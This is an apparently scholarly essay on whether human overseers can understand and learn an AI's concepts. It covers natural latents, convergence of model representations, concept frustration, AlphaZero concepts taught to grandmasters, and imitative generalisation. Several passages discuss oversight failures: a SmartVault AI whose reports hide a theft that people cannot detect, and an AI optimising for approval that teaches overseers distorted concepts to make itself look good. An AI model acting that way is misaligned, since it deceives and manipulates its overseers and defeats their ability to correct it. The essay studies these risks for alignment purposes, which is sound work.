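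Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the AI's concepts don't match ours and have no short description in human terms. They point to large language models, whose internal activity contains some structure that people recognise and a great deal that they don't. Overseers can't tell whether such a model is describing what it computed or only predicting what a person would say. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a model explaining its reasoning may substitute the closest human concept for its own. For example, a model might diagnose a disease from a faint pattern spread across a whole X-ray but attribute the diagnosis to a cloudy patch in the left lung. A radiologist who checked the patch would be checking something that had little effect on the diagnosis.

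### Natural latents

In some cases a translation has to exist, however strange the AI's variables are. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when.

Take a sealed box of gas that has settled down, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The regions are related, since if one is hot then so is the other. A person explains this by a latent variable, temperature. A variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* over the two regions if it meets two conditions:

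- **Mediation.** Once you know $\Lambda$, neither region tells you anything more about the other: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Either region alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$: there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one region doesn't help you predict how they move in the other, because countless collisions have erased any connection between them.

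Suppose an AI explains the same gas with some other variable $M$, which might be a list of molecules or a quantity that no physicist has named. As long as $M$ mediates, it determines the temperature. Once we fix $M$, the two regions are independent, and so are their thermometer readings. But the readings are always equal, so both thermometers have the same probability $q$ of reading 20 degrees. By independence, the probability that the first reads 20 and the second does not is $q(1-q)$. This must be zero because the readings never differ, so $q$ is 0 or 1, which means that $M$ determines whether the thermometers read 20.

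Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If a person's concept mediates, and any mediating variable the AI might use is guaranteed to determine it, then the concept is a natural latent. One variable the AI could use is $X_1$, the complete state of the first region. It mediates because someone who already knows everything about the first region has nothing left to learn about it from the second. The guarantee therefore requires that $X_1$ alone determine the person's concept, and by the same argument $X_2$ alone must determine it too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

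### A coin with an unknown bias

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss) and work through an example.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Before the first toss, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person thinks only in terms of which side came up more often in the first 1,000 tosses, while the AI represents the coin's exact bias.

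The bias mediates perfectly, because the tosses are independent once you know it. The winning side is almost redundant. The second batch nearly always has the same winner, except when the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 tosses locates the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the doubtful coins are those with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53. They make up about 6% of the possibilities, and for each of them the winner is uncertain by up to one bit, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then limits how uncertain the person's concept can be for someone who knows the AI's variable:

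$$H(\text{winning side} \mid \text{bias}) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{mediation}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{redundancy}} = 0 + 2(0.058) \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

Without the AI's variable, the uncertainty would be a full bit. The guarantee is cautious, since the true figure is about 0.04.

Translation in the other direction fails. If all you know is that heads won, the bias could be almost anything from a half to one. The theorem doesn't guarantee translation in this direction, because the winning side does not mediate between the batches. Someone who knows that heads won the first batch would predict the second much better after hearing that the score was 950 to 50.

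### What the theorem offers an overseer

If a human concept is a natural latent over things that people and the AI both predict, the AI's variables determine it. The coin example shows that the human concept only needs to be redundant, provided that the AI's variables mediate. This is encouraging because many everyday concepts are redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which you can work out from any small patch of the bike in a photograph.

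People may be able to express an AI concept that is not a natural latent, but this is not guaranteed. Even a natural latent can be translated only for people whose own variables explain the same dependence. Suppose that households sharing a well tend to fall ill together because contaminated water makes nearly every household that drinks it ill. Contamination is then roughly a natural latent over the health of two such households. If a villager thinks that some wells are cursed, that belief carries the same information, and an AI could report contamination by saying which wells are cursed. This would not work for a villager who thinks the pattern is a coincidence, because that villager has no variable that corresponds to contamination.

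The guarantee also requires the two agents to agree about the observables, meaning that they give the same probabilities to everything that might happen to $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about the rest of the world. Suppose a person and a robot both have a video, and the robot also has a laser scanner. If they agree about the video, the theorem covers concepts that explain it. It doesn't cover variables that the robot needs only to predict the laser returns, because the person makes no predictions about those. Agreement can fail even when both see the same things. The models that recognised race in X-rays detected a dependence between the image and the patient's record that radiologists did not expect, so the theorem doesn't apply to whatever variable explains it. Cases like this, in which the AI has detected a connection that people have missed, are the ones that create blind spots.

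A small error in bits can also hide a serious failure. In the vault example, there was a 5% chance of theft, and one thief in a hundred could fake a flawless video. If a scale is added under the pedestal and this thief can fool it too, an undetectable theft happens in one case out of 2,000. Either instrument alone then leaves about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. By this measure, the diamond's presence is nearly redundant, and the theorem guarantees that the AI's variables determine it to within about 0.012 bits. But an AI that represented only what the instruments show would also meet that guarantee, because the error is an average over all possible outcomes and rare deceptions barely affect it.

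Finally, we can know that $M$ determines a concept without knowing how long the translation is or how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Even if the theorem shows that a direct translator exists, training might produce a human simulator.

### Will an AI's concepts be alien?

Wentworth and Lorell suspect that many kinds of mind will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can pass only limited information between its parts has a reason to represent it. They offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem. Their view is a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that very different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

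In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this hypothesis is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has written that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. Wentworth thinks that if Yudkowsky is right about this, at least where it matters, a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate.

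His argument begins with an AI that has no faithful equivalent of human words, so it cannot faithfully follow instructions given in them. If such an AI wanted to keep humans around, it would be preserving its own notion of "humans", and might replace us with something that took fewer resources and fitted that notion equally well. Methods for reading its internal activity would find rough correlates of human concepts, but these would stop matching the concepts in new situations. This version is deliberately extreme. Wentworth takes Yudkowsky to expect that a faithful translation exists but is very long in the AI's terms, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

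If natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation, and all of these methods might succeed. Overseers would still have to find the translation and get the AI to use it. Wentworth considers this scenario more likely and gives Yudkowsky's view a weight of perhaps 10% to 20%.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more graded view than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern possible actions, and most when they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, and an AI with nothing like effort may lack the concept. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves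 them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He also guesses that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether developers can reliably point an AI at *any* target, even one it can represent. Wentworth doubts this, since he does not expect current training methods to achieve that either.

On Yudkowsky's graded view, overseers could hope for a sound answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" but should be more suspicious of answers to "Is this plan easy to undo?" or "Would people be happy with the result?" The plain questions of narrow elicitation are mostly safe on either view, but the questions overseers would most like to hand over to an AI are riskier.

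Another commenter reasonably objects that an AI has to predict people, and people's behaviour depends on what they find easy, painful or worth having. Natural latents make this objection more precise. If one reader gets through a page quickly, another probably will too, and much of this correlation comes from how easy the page is to understand. An AI that predicts both readers well needs variables that account for the correlation, whether or not the AI ever experiences effort. This supports the view that human values are somewhere in the AI's model of the world. It gives no reason to think that the AI shares them, as the commenter agrees, and it doesn't show that the translation into human concepts is short.

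### Do models converge on the same representations?

Researchers can look for concepts that existing AI systems share. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

One of their tests used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, then did the same for its caption with a language model. The score is the average fraction of the ten pictures whose captions are on the second list, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher, even though they had learned from text and the vision models from images.

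*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that three claims are easy to confuse: that models share some structure, that they share more of it as they improve, and that the structure represents the world accurately. Overseers would also need people to share that structure.

Later work casts doubt on the claim that models are growing more similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can look alike merely because they are large. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer corresponded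 to the pictures, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

The correction made little difference to the test with lists of neighbours, where scores still had a correlation of about 0.85 with the ranking of language models by ability. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close together, but not on the overall layout. They call this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis.

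In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove a real trend. CKA similarity on shuffled data varies from layer to layer, and a single layer with many effective dimensions can raise the threshold for the whole model. In one family of language models with only three sizes, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, using either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

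Their other results make it hard to rely heavily on any of these trends. At the middle layer of one family, preparing the data differently changed the correlation with size from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour test. Neighbour scores also depend on the number of pictures used. With lists of ten neighbours, the typical score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384. Chance agreement also falls, and part of the drop occurs because the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger collection, so the test checks finer distinctions. Still, two models may both represent a picture of a dog as closer to a wolf than to a bus, but differ on which of a thousand dogs it most resembles.

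Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that newer language models still follow the neighbour trend when the captions are clean and informative. With detailed captions written by people, the language models' similarity to vision models had a correlation of 0.66 with their scores on a broad test of knowledge, but no significant correlation with their scores on mathematical word problems. The best pairs of vision and language models overlapped by a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. On another collection of pictures, about 100 dimensions, out of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120, captured most of the agreement. The other dimensions may be mostly noise or matters of wording, but they would also include any distinction that only one of the models draws.

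Models can also represent a problem similarly at first and then process it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Except in mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897 overall) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). But untrained networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), the kind of inflation that Gröger and colleagues warn about. The difference between early and late layers seems more informative than either average alone.

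### Do they converge on ours?

Even if several models share a concept, people may not have it. Because models learn from similar data by similar methods, they could all arrive at a concept that no human has had.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared image classifiers with the brains of two macaque monkeys. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in a model's or a monkey's neural activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction shows how boat-like or car-like it is for that model or monkey. The correlation between the two monkeys' positions was 0.57, and it was about the same between pairs of models, but it averaged only 0.29 between models and monkeys. More accurate models tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation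 of −0.70 between similarity and accuracy on a standard image test. Training on larger datasets did not close the gap. The sample is small, with two monkeys and about 100 recorded neurons each, but the result shows that models can have similar representations that differ from a brain's.

Studies of human brains, by contrast, mostly suggest that AI models become more like the brain as they improve. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that as vision models perform better, they become more similar both to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) finds the same link between performance and similarity to the brain in both language and vision models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, review 25 brain-imaging studies and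 judge that they broadly support convergence. One study in the review is a serious exception. When its researchers compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activity. If the formula works, the model contains information that the brain also uses. An overseer needs to translate in the same direction, from the AI's state to human concepts, and Lang and Forré's proposal for belief models also relies on a linear translation. But a model's activity could predict brain activity perfectly even if the model represents many things that the brain does not, because the formula can give them zero weight.

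Human judgements are closer to what overseers contribute. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports experiments in which people's judgements of similarity had much the same structure for pictures as for language. Models based on large language models accounted for that structure best. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, both people and language models rated how similar pairs of things were. The ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human structure closely, though not perfectly. However, the models had trouble reproducing the differences between individuals.

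The broadest comparison of language models with people is *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 50 models on tasks from 258 published experiments on common sense, including judgements of cause, blame, emotion and physical events. The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers in the text experiments and 43% in the video experiments. When the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other, the figures were 93% and 92%. Larger and newer models came closer to people's answers, but improved much more slowly here than on tests of mathematics and coding.

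This is weak evidence against Hewitt and colleagues' prediction that machines which outperform people will move further from human concepts. It is weak because an AI can learn to predict people's judgements of blame while using quite different concepts in its own work, and because the experiments test distinctions that people already draw.

Nearly all of the research on convergence uses material that people already have concepts for. The pictures are of boats, chairs and dogs, and people wrote most of the captions. Such tests can show that an AI has a counterpart for a human concept, which is encouraging for anyone building a direct translator, but they are poorly suited to finding a concept that the AI has and people lack. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* notes that many methods for interpreting a model's internal activity have the same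 weakness, because they use labelled examples to look for a concept the researcher already has. Researchers can use labelled pictures of stripes to test whether a model represents stripes, but they can't label examples of a concept they don't have.

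## Can people learn an AI's concepts fast enough to keep judging it?

Overseers who lack a concept may be able to learn it from the AI that has it. For this to improve their judgement, someone has to notice that a concept is missing, extract it from the AI and teach it to the overseers, who then have to use it when they judge what the AI does. Researchers have started work on the first three steps but have barely tested the last.

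### Noticing that a concept is missing

People sometimes discover that an AI's concepts differ from theirs because the result looks wrong to them. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI adds cartoons and bright colours, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. The paper proposes that the AI list the qualities it is attending to, so that the person can add what is missing. This helps once the person has seen a poster they don't like, but if they have a blind spot, the result won't look wrong to them.

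Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs of a missing concept in the concepts people already have. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but diving into the ocean brings both closer. The two distances stop behaving as expected because the traveller lacks a third concept, depth.

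To turn this into a test, they train three models on the internal activity of a larger AI. One has to predict an outcome using only concepts that people have named, and it assigns each of them a direction in that activity. A sparse autoencoder finds further directions that nobody has named. The last model predicts the outcome however it likes, which shows how much each direction matters to the prediction. Parisini and colleagues use this information to weight their measure of similarity between directions. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two human concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to an unnamed direction $j$. The three show *concept frustration* when

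$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\, S_{2j}).$$

For the traveller, $Z_{12}$ is negative because the two distances move in opposite directions. Depth moves in the opposite direction to each of them, so the product on the right is positive. This is unusual, because two quantities that both move opposite to a third normally move together.

This is normally true, but not logically necessary. The hours a person spends on sleep, work and leisure can all be negatively correlated with one another, since the day has only 24. Frustration therefore suggests that the human concepts leave something out, but it will sometimes be a false alarm.

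The test worked in simulations, where frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one. On real data, Parisini and colleagues deliberately left out a concept. One model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines with concepts for positive and negative sentiment, but not for its intensity. Another had to tell gulls from terns without the concept of a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, restoring the missing concept reduced frustration, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488).

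These results leave a large gap, because a missing concept can matter without causing frustration. On the simulation's flat Earth, depth still affected whether a treasure was within reach, but it caused no frustration because it was unrelated to the two familiar distances. The robot hand seems to be a similar case, since its evaluators knew how far across and how far up the hand was, and depth need not be related to either. A simpler sign of a missing concept would be that a model limited to human concepts predicts worse than an unrestricted one, which can happen with or without frustration.

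But both signs depend on knowing the true outcomes. If the evaluators who mistook hovering for grasping had also supplied the labels, those labels would not have depended on depth, and neither sign would have appeared. The approach is therefore most promising in fields such as medicine, where doctors eventually find out who was ill.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The fullest attempt at the next two steps comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

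AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones that it explored and rated lower. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that continuation:

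$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a worse one. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality points the other way. The software then searches for a direction that satisfies all the inequalities and involves as few of the network's units as possible. Nobody has to say in advance what the concept is.

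The researchers looked where new ideas seemed most likely. They used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger player would expect to score about 61%. They also compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on grandmasters' games, and concentrated on two layers where activity varied more for AlphaZero's games. In one of these layers, the activity varied along 8,269 independent dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'.

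This produced far more candidates than anyone could study, so they applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by *teachability*. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. To pass, a concept had to help the student on the unseen positions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

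The second filter was *novelty*. They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in the network's activity, first on AlphaZero's games and then on human games. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

The rejection of the other 98% does not show that people cannot learn them, since many of those directions were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. The novelty filter also tests only whether an idea shows up in the games people play, and grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely get to use.

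One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White has to place a bishop. A grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, lets Black chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The detour seems to waste a move, but Black's pawn advance weakens the king's defences, which lets White make a queen sacrifice a few moves later that would otherwise lose. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what this position has in common with others that illustrate the same concept.

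### What four grandmasters learned

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or explanations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

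| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but grandmaster 4 solved only one more puzzle and grandmaster 3 only two more. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

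Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. Their published counts of rises, ties and falls don't seem to allow such a small error. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11 and match those counts must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence of improvement, but it is weaker than it sounds because the thirteen changes came from only four people. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

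A bigger problem is that the experiment had no human control group. The researchers in effect gave the AI student a control by also training it on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then took the same test. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something more general than the concepts, such as "look for the strange move". Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that players at this level already search for unusual ideas. That is plausible, but a control group of four more grandmasters would have been better evidence. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, which prevents a deliberate difference in difficulty. However, with four puzzles per concept in each test, a large difference could still arise by chance.

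Agreement with AlphaZero is a fair but imperfect measure of learning in chess. It is fair because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But a player gets no credit for choosing a different move that is nearly as good, or for understanding the idea if they then overthink and reject it. The 2023 preprint describes a grandmaster who overthought in this way, mentioning AlphaZero's move but choosing another. A player could also get credit for finding the right move for the wrong reason.

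Despite these weaknesses, I find it hard to dismiss the result entirely.

The pupils were already among the world's best chess players, they had only a few examples to learn from, and nobody told them what the examples had in common. But most evaluators are not among the best in the field they judge, and they may need much more help.

### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned without names for the concepts, which makes it hard to discuss what they learned. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for such concepts. They accept that a long description in ordinary language may capture any given concept, but a word is quicker to use and can be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also expect new words to guard against wishful thinking. If researchers find a unit in a network that responds to cheerful text and call it the "sentiment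 neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. With an unfamiliar label, they are more likely to remember that they don't yet know what it tracks. People still have to learn what each new word means.

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers until requests containing the word produce the right kind of answer. Researchers have used this method to make words for the human ideas of length and diversity, and one for answers the model itself rates as good.

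In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested such words more thoroughly on Gemma, a small model. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

The researchers then asked the model what the words meant, although it had never seen them defined. To check a description, they substituted it for the word in the request and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The longer descriptions produced 83% of the change in behavior on average, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%.

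One synonym shows why this check isn't enough for overseers. The researchers had trained a word to mean "answer in a single sentence", and the model, Gemma, offered "lack" as a synonym. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a different and larger model, also gave much shorter answers. "Lack" evidently means something like brevity to both models, but no English speaker would have guessed this. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. People may therefore learn nothing, or something false, from a description that controls a model very well.

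For overseers, the better test is what a person can do after the lesson. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a concept through conversation, with examples and quizzes, and that researchers then ask the person to predict whether the concept applies to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets the harder test of whether scientists can use what an AI taught them to solve problems they couldn't solve before. The grandmasters came close to passing this harder test. Neither test has yet been applied to the coined words, nearly all of which stood for concepts people already had.

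### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Scientists have also begun to learn from examining the internals of models trained on biological data. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes work on Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in a blood sample. Researchers expected it to rely on the chemical marks, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. When they traced its decisions, they found that these depended mostly on nine internal features, all strongly correlated with the length of the fragments.

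They then built a simple formula that a person can read and check, using eleven measurements of fragment length. It scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Similar formulas based on the chemical marks or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored about 0.55. The test group was so small that the true score for fragment length could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95.

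People did learn something from the model's internals here, but it was a new use for an old concept. Biologists were already using fragment length to look for cancer and hadn't thought to connect it with Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire cautions that the lengths may reflect how researchers collected the data, and only further experiments can settle whether they do.

Researchers never found the cue that let X-ray models recognise race, but in this case a familiar quantity accounted for much of the model's success, so people could learn it almost at once. How long people take to learn an AI's concept probably depends heavily on whether it is a new combination of concepts they already have, like the bishop's detour, or has no components they know.

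### From learning a concept to judging with it

The grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves, but an overseer has to tell when an AI's choice is bad. The grandmasters studied only AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and they were scored on whether they agreed with them. Someone could do well on such a test and become worse at oversight by learning to trust strange moves in general.

A more direct test, which none of the studies above ran, would mix AlphaZero's best plans with plausible plans that misuse the same idea, such as a queen sacrifice in a position where Black has not weakened the king's defences. Researchers could then see whether players who had learned the concept rejected more of the bad plans than players who hadn't.

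Overseers also take a risk when they learn a concept from the system they are supposed to judge. An AI optimising for approval could teach a slightly distorted version of the concept that made its own behaviour look good. Chess players can test what they learn by playing the position out and seeing who wins, and the Alzheimer's researchers could check their formula against diagnoses. Where no such check exists, overseers who learn from the AI may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

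### Why training may outpace science

Even if every step works, people may learn too slowly, as Christiano and colleagues argued in their 2021 report on the SmartVault. If the vault's AI might use a trick that no human understands, the natural response is to improve human understanding. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people understood everything the vault's AI did.

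Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well. They object that people might need more effort than the vault's AI to acquire the same knowledge. The AI learns through *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. People learn by making changes that they understand, which Christiano and colleagues loosely call "doing science". Either process could take less effort for a given kind of knowledge.

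DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might predict almost any shape correctly, but a system that could also explain to a biologist why a protein folds as it does might be far more expensive to train. Biologists could end up with excellent predictions without understanding how the system made them.

The computation needed to teach people an AI's concepts matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the AI without any safeguards. If keeping people up to date takes ten times as much, developers may skip it. Within the smaller budget, a human simulator that shares people's best understanding of the vault still fails to report a theft that depends on something they haven't learned.

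The argument shows that gradient descent could take fewer resources, but not that it usually does. The argument also depends on how much time and money are available. A society willing to slow down or pay more for AI it could understand would have less to fear from this problem.

Learning a concept can also be much faster than discovering it. Students learn calculus in a year, though mathematicians took centuries to develop it. In the AlphaZero study, an AI student trained briefly on a small set of examples reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training to reach. The student learned by gradient descent, as AlphaZero did, so the result is weak evidence about people. But it does suggest that teaching a concept can take much less training than discovering it, provided that someone can extract the concept first.

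### Imitative generalisation

*Imitative generalisation* is the idea that if gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, people could use it to find knowledge for themselves. Christiano and colleagues discuss it as a reply to their own argument.

Think of everything that people might come to believe about the vault as a handbook, $z$. A program searches through possible handbooks for the one that would help people most:

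$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{i} \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

Here $x_i$ is the start of a video and the vault's actions, $y_i$ is what the camera showed next, and $P_{\text{human}}$ is the probability that people would give to $y_i$ if they had read the handbook and had AI assistants to help them apply it. Real people can't read millions of handbooks, so another model learns to predict how they would answer. The winning handbook might include a chapter on transistors that explains how to corrupt a camera's memory. Someone who had read it could recognise the trick and label the theft correctly.

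This approach is appealing because nobody has to discover the chapter on transistors by ordinary research. The search selects the chapter because it improves predictions, much as training selects the contents of the vault's AI, but people must be able to use the result.

Christiano and colleagues then describe how this could fail. The search rewards only prediction, so the best handbook might describe the vault entirely in terms of some unfamiliar quantity and never mention diamonds. The researchers hope it would instead add to what people already believe and leave concepts like "diamond" and "robber" in place. People who followed a handbook without those concepts could predict every frame of the video, yet have no way to say whether the diamond was still there, because they would have adopted the AI's concepts and lost the connection to their own.

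They compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. We could run the code and watch ourselves walk around, but we would still have to work out which parts of it were people. They think this might take only a few years, because the right correspondence between the code and people might "click into place" once someone found it. Discovering the code ourselves would take much longer, perhaps tens of thousands of years. But they can't say how people would recognise the right correspondence in general. If developers train a system to find it, the system may learn to simulate human beliefs instead, which is the problem they started with.

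Chess provides some evidence both for and against the idea that a very capable system would use familiar human concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal activity, although the program was trained without human games. This suggests that at least some human concepts are useful enough for a stronger player to learn without human examples. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones.

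The second result is less alarming than it seems, because the network still computes something close to the human concepts on the way to its decision, and a translator could read them from the early layers. But the final decision seems to depend on something else, so an overseer who knew only the human concepts would miss part of the reason for the move. Neither study's network discarded human concepts completely, unlike the handbook in the counterexample.

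### How many concepts do people need to learn?

A simple calculation shows what determines whether people can learn an AI's concepts fast enough to keep judging it. All the numbers here are assumptions, since nobody has measured them and there is no agreed way to count concepts.

Suppose an AI acquires $N$ concepts a month that people lack. A fraction $r$ of them are reward-relevant. For a fraction $b$ of these, overseers can't detect the difference in some other way, such as by waiting for the results, so the concept lies in a blind spot. If overseers can learn $L$ concepts a month, and always choose the right ones, the number of unlearned concepts that matter grows each month by

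$$N r b - L,$$

or doesn't grow at all if this is negative. With $L = 12$, three imaginary AIs compare as follows:

| New concepts a month | Share that is reward-relevant | Share of those in a blind spot | Concepts people need to learn a month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 | 96 |

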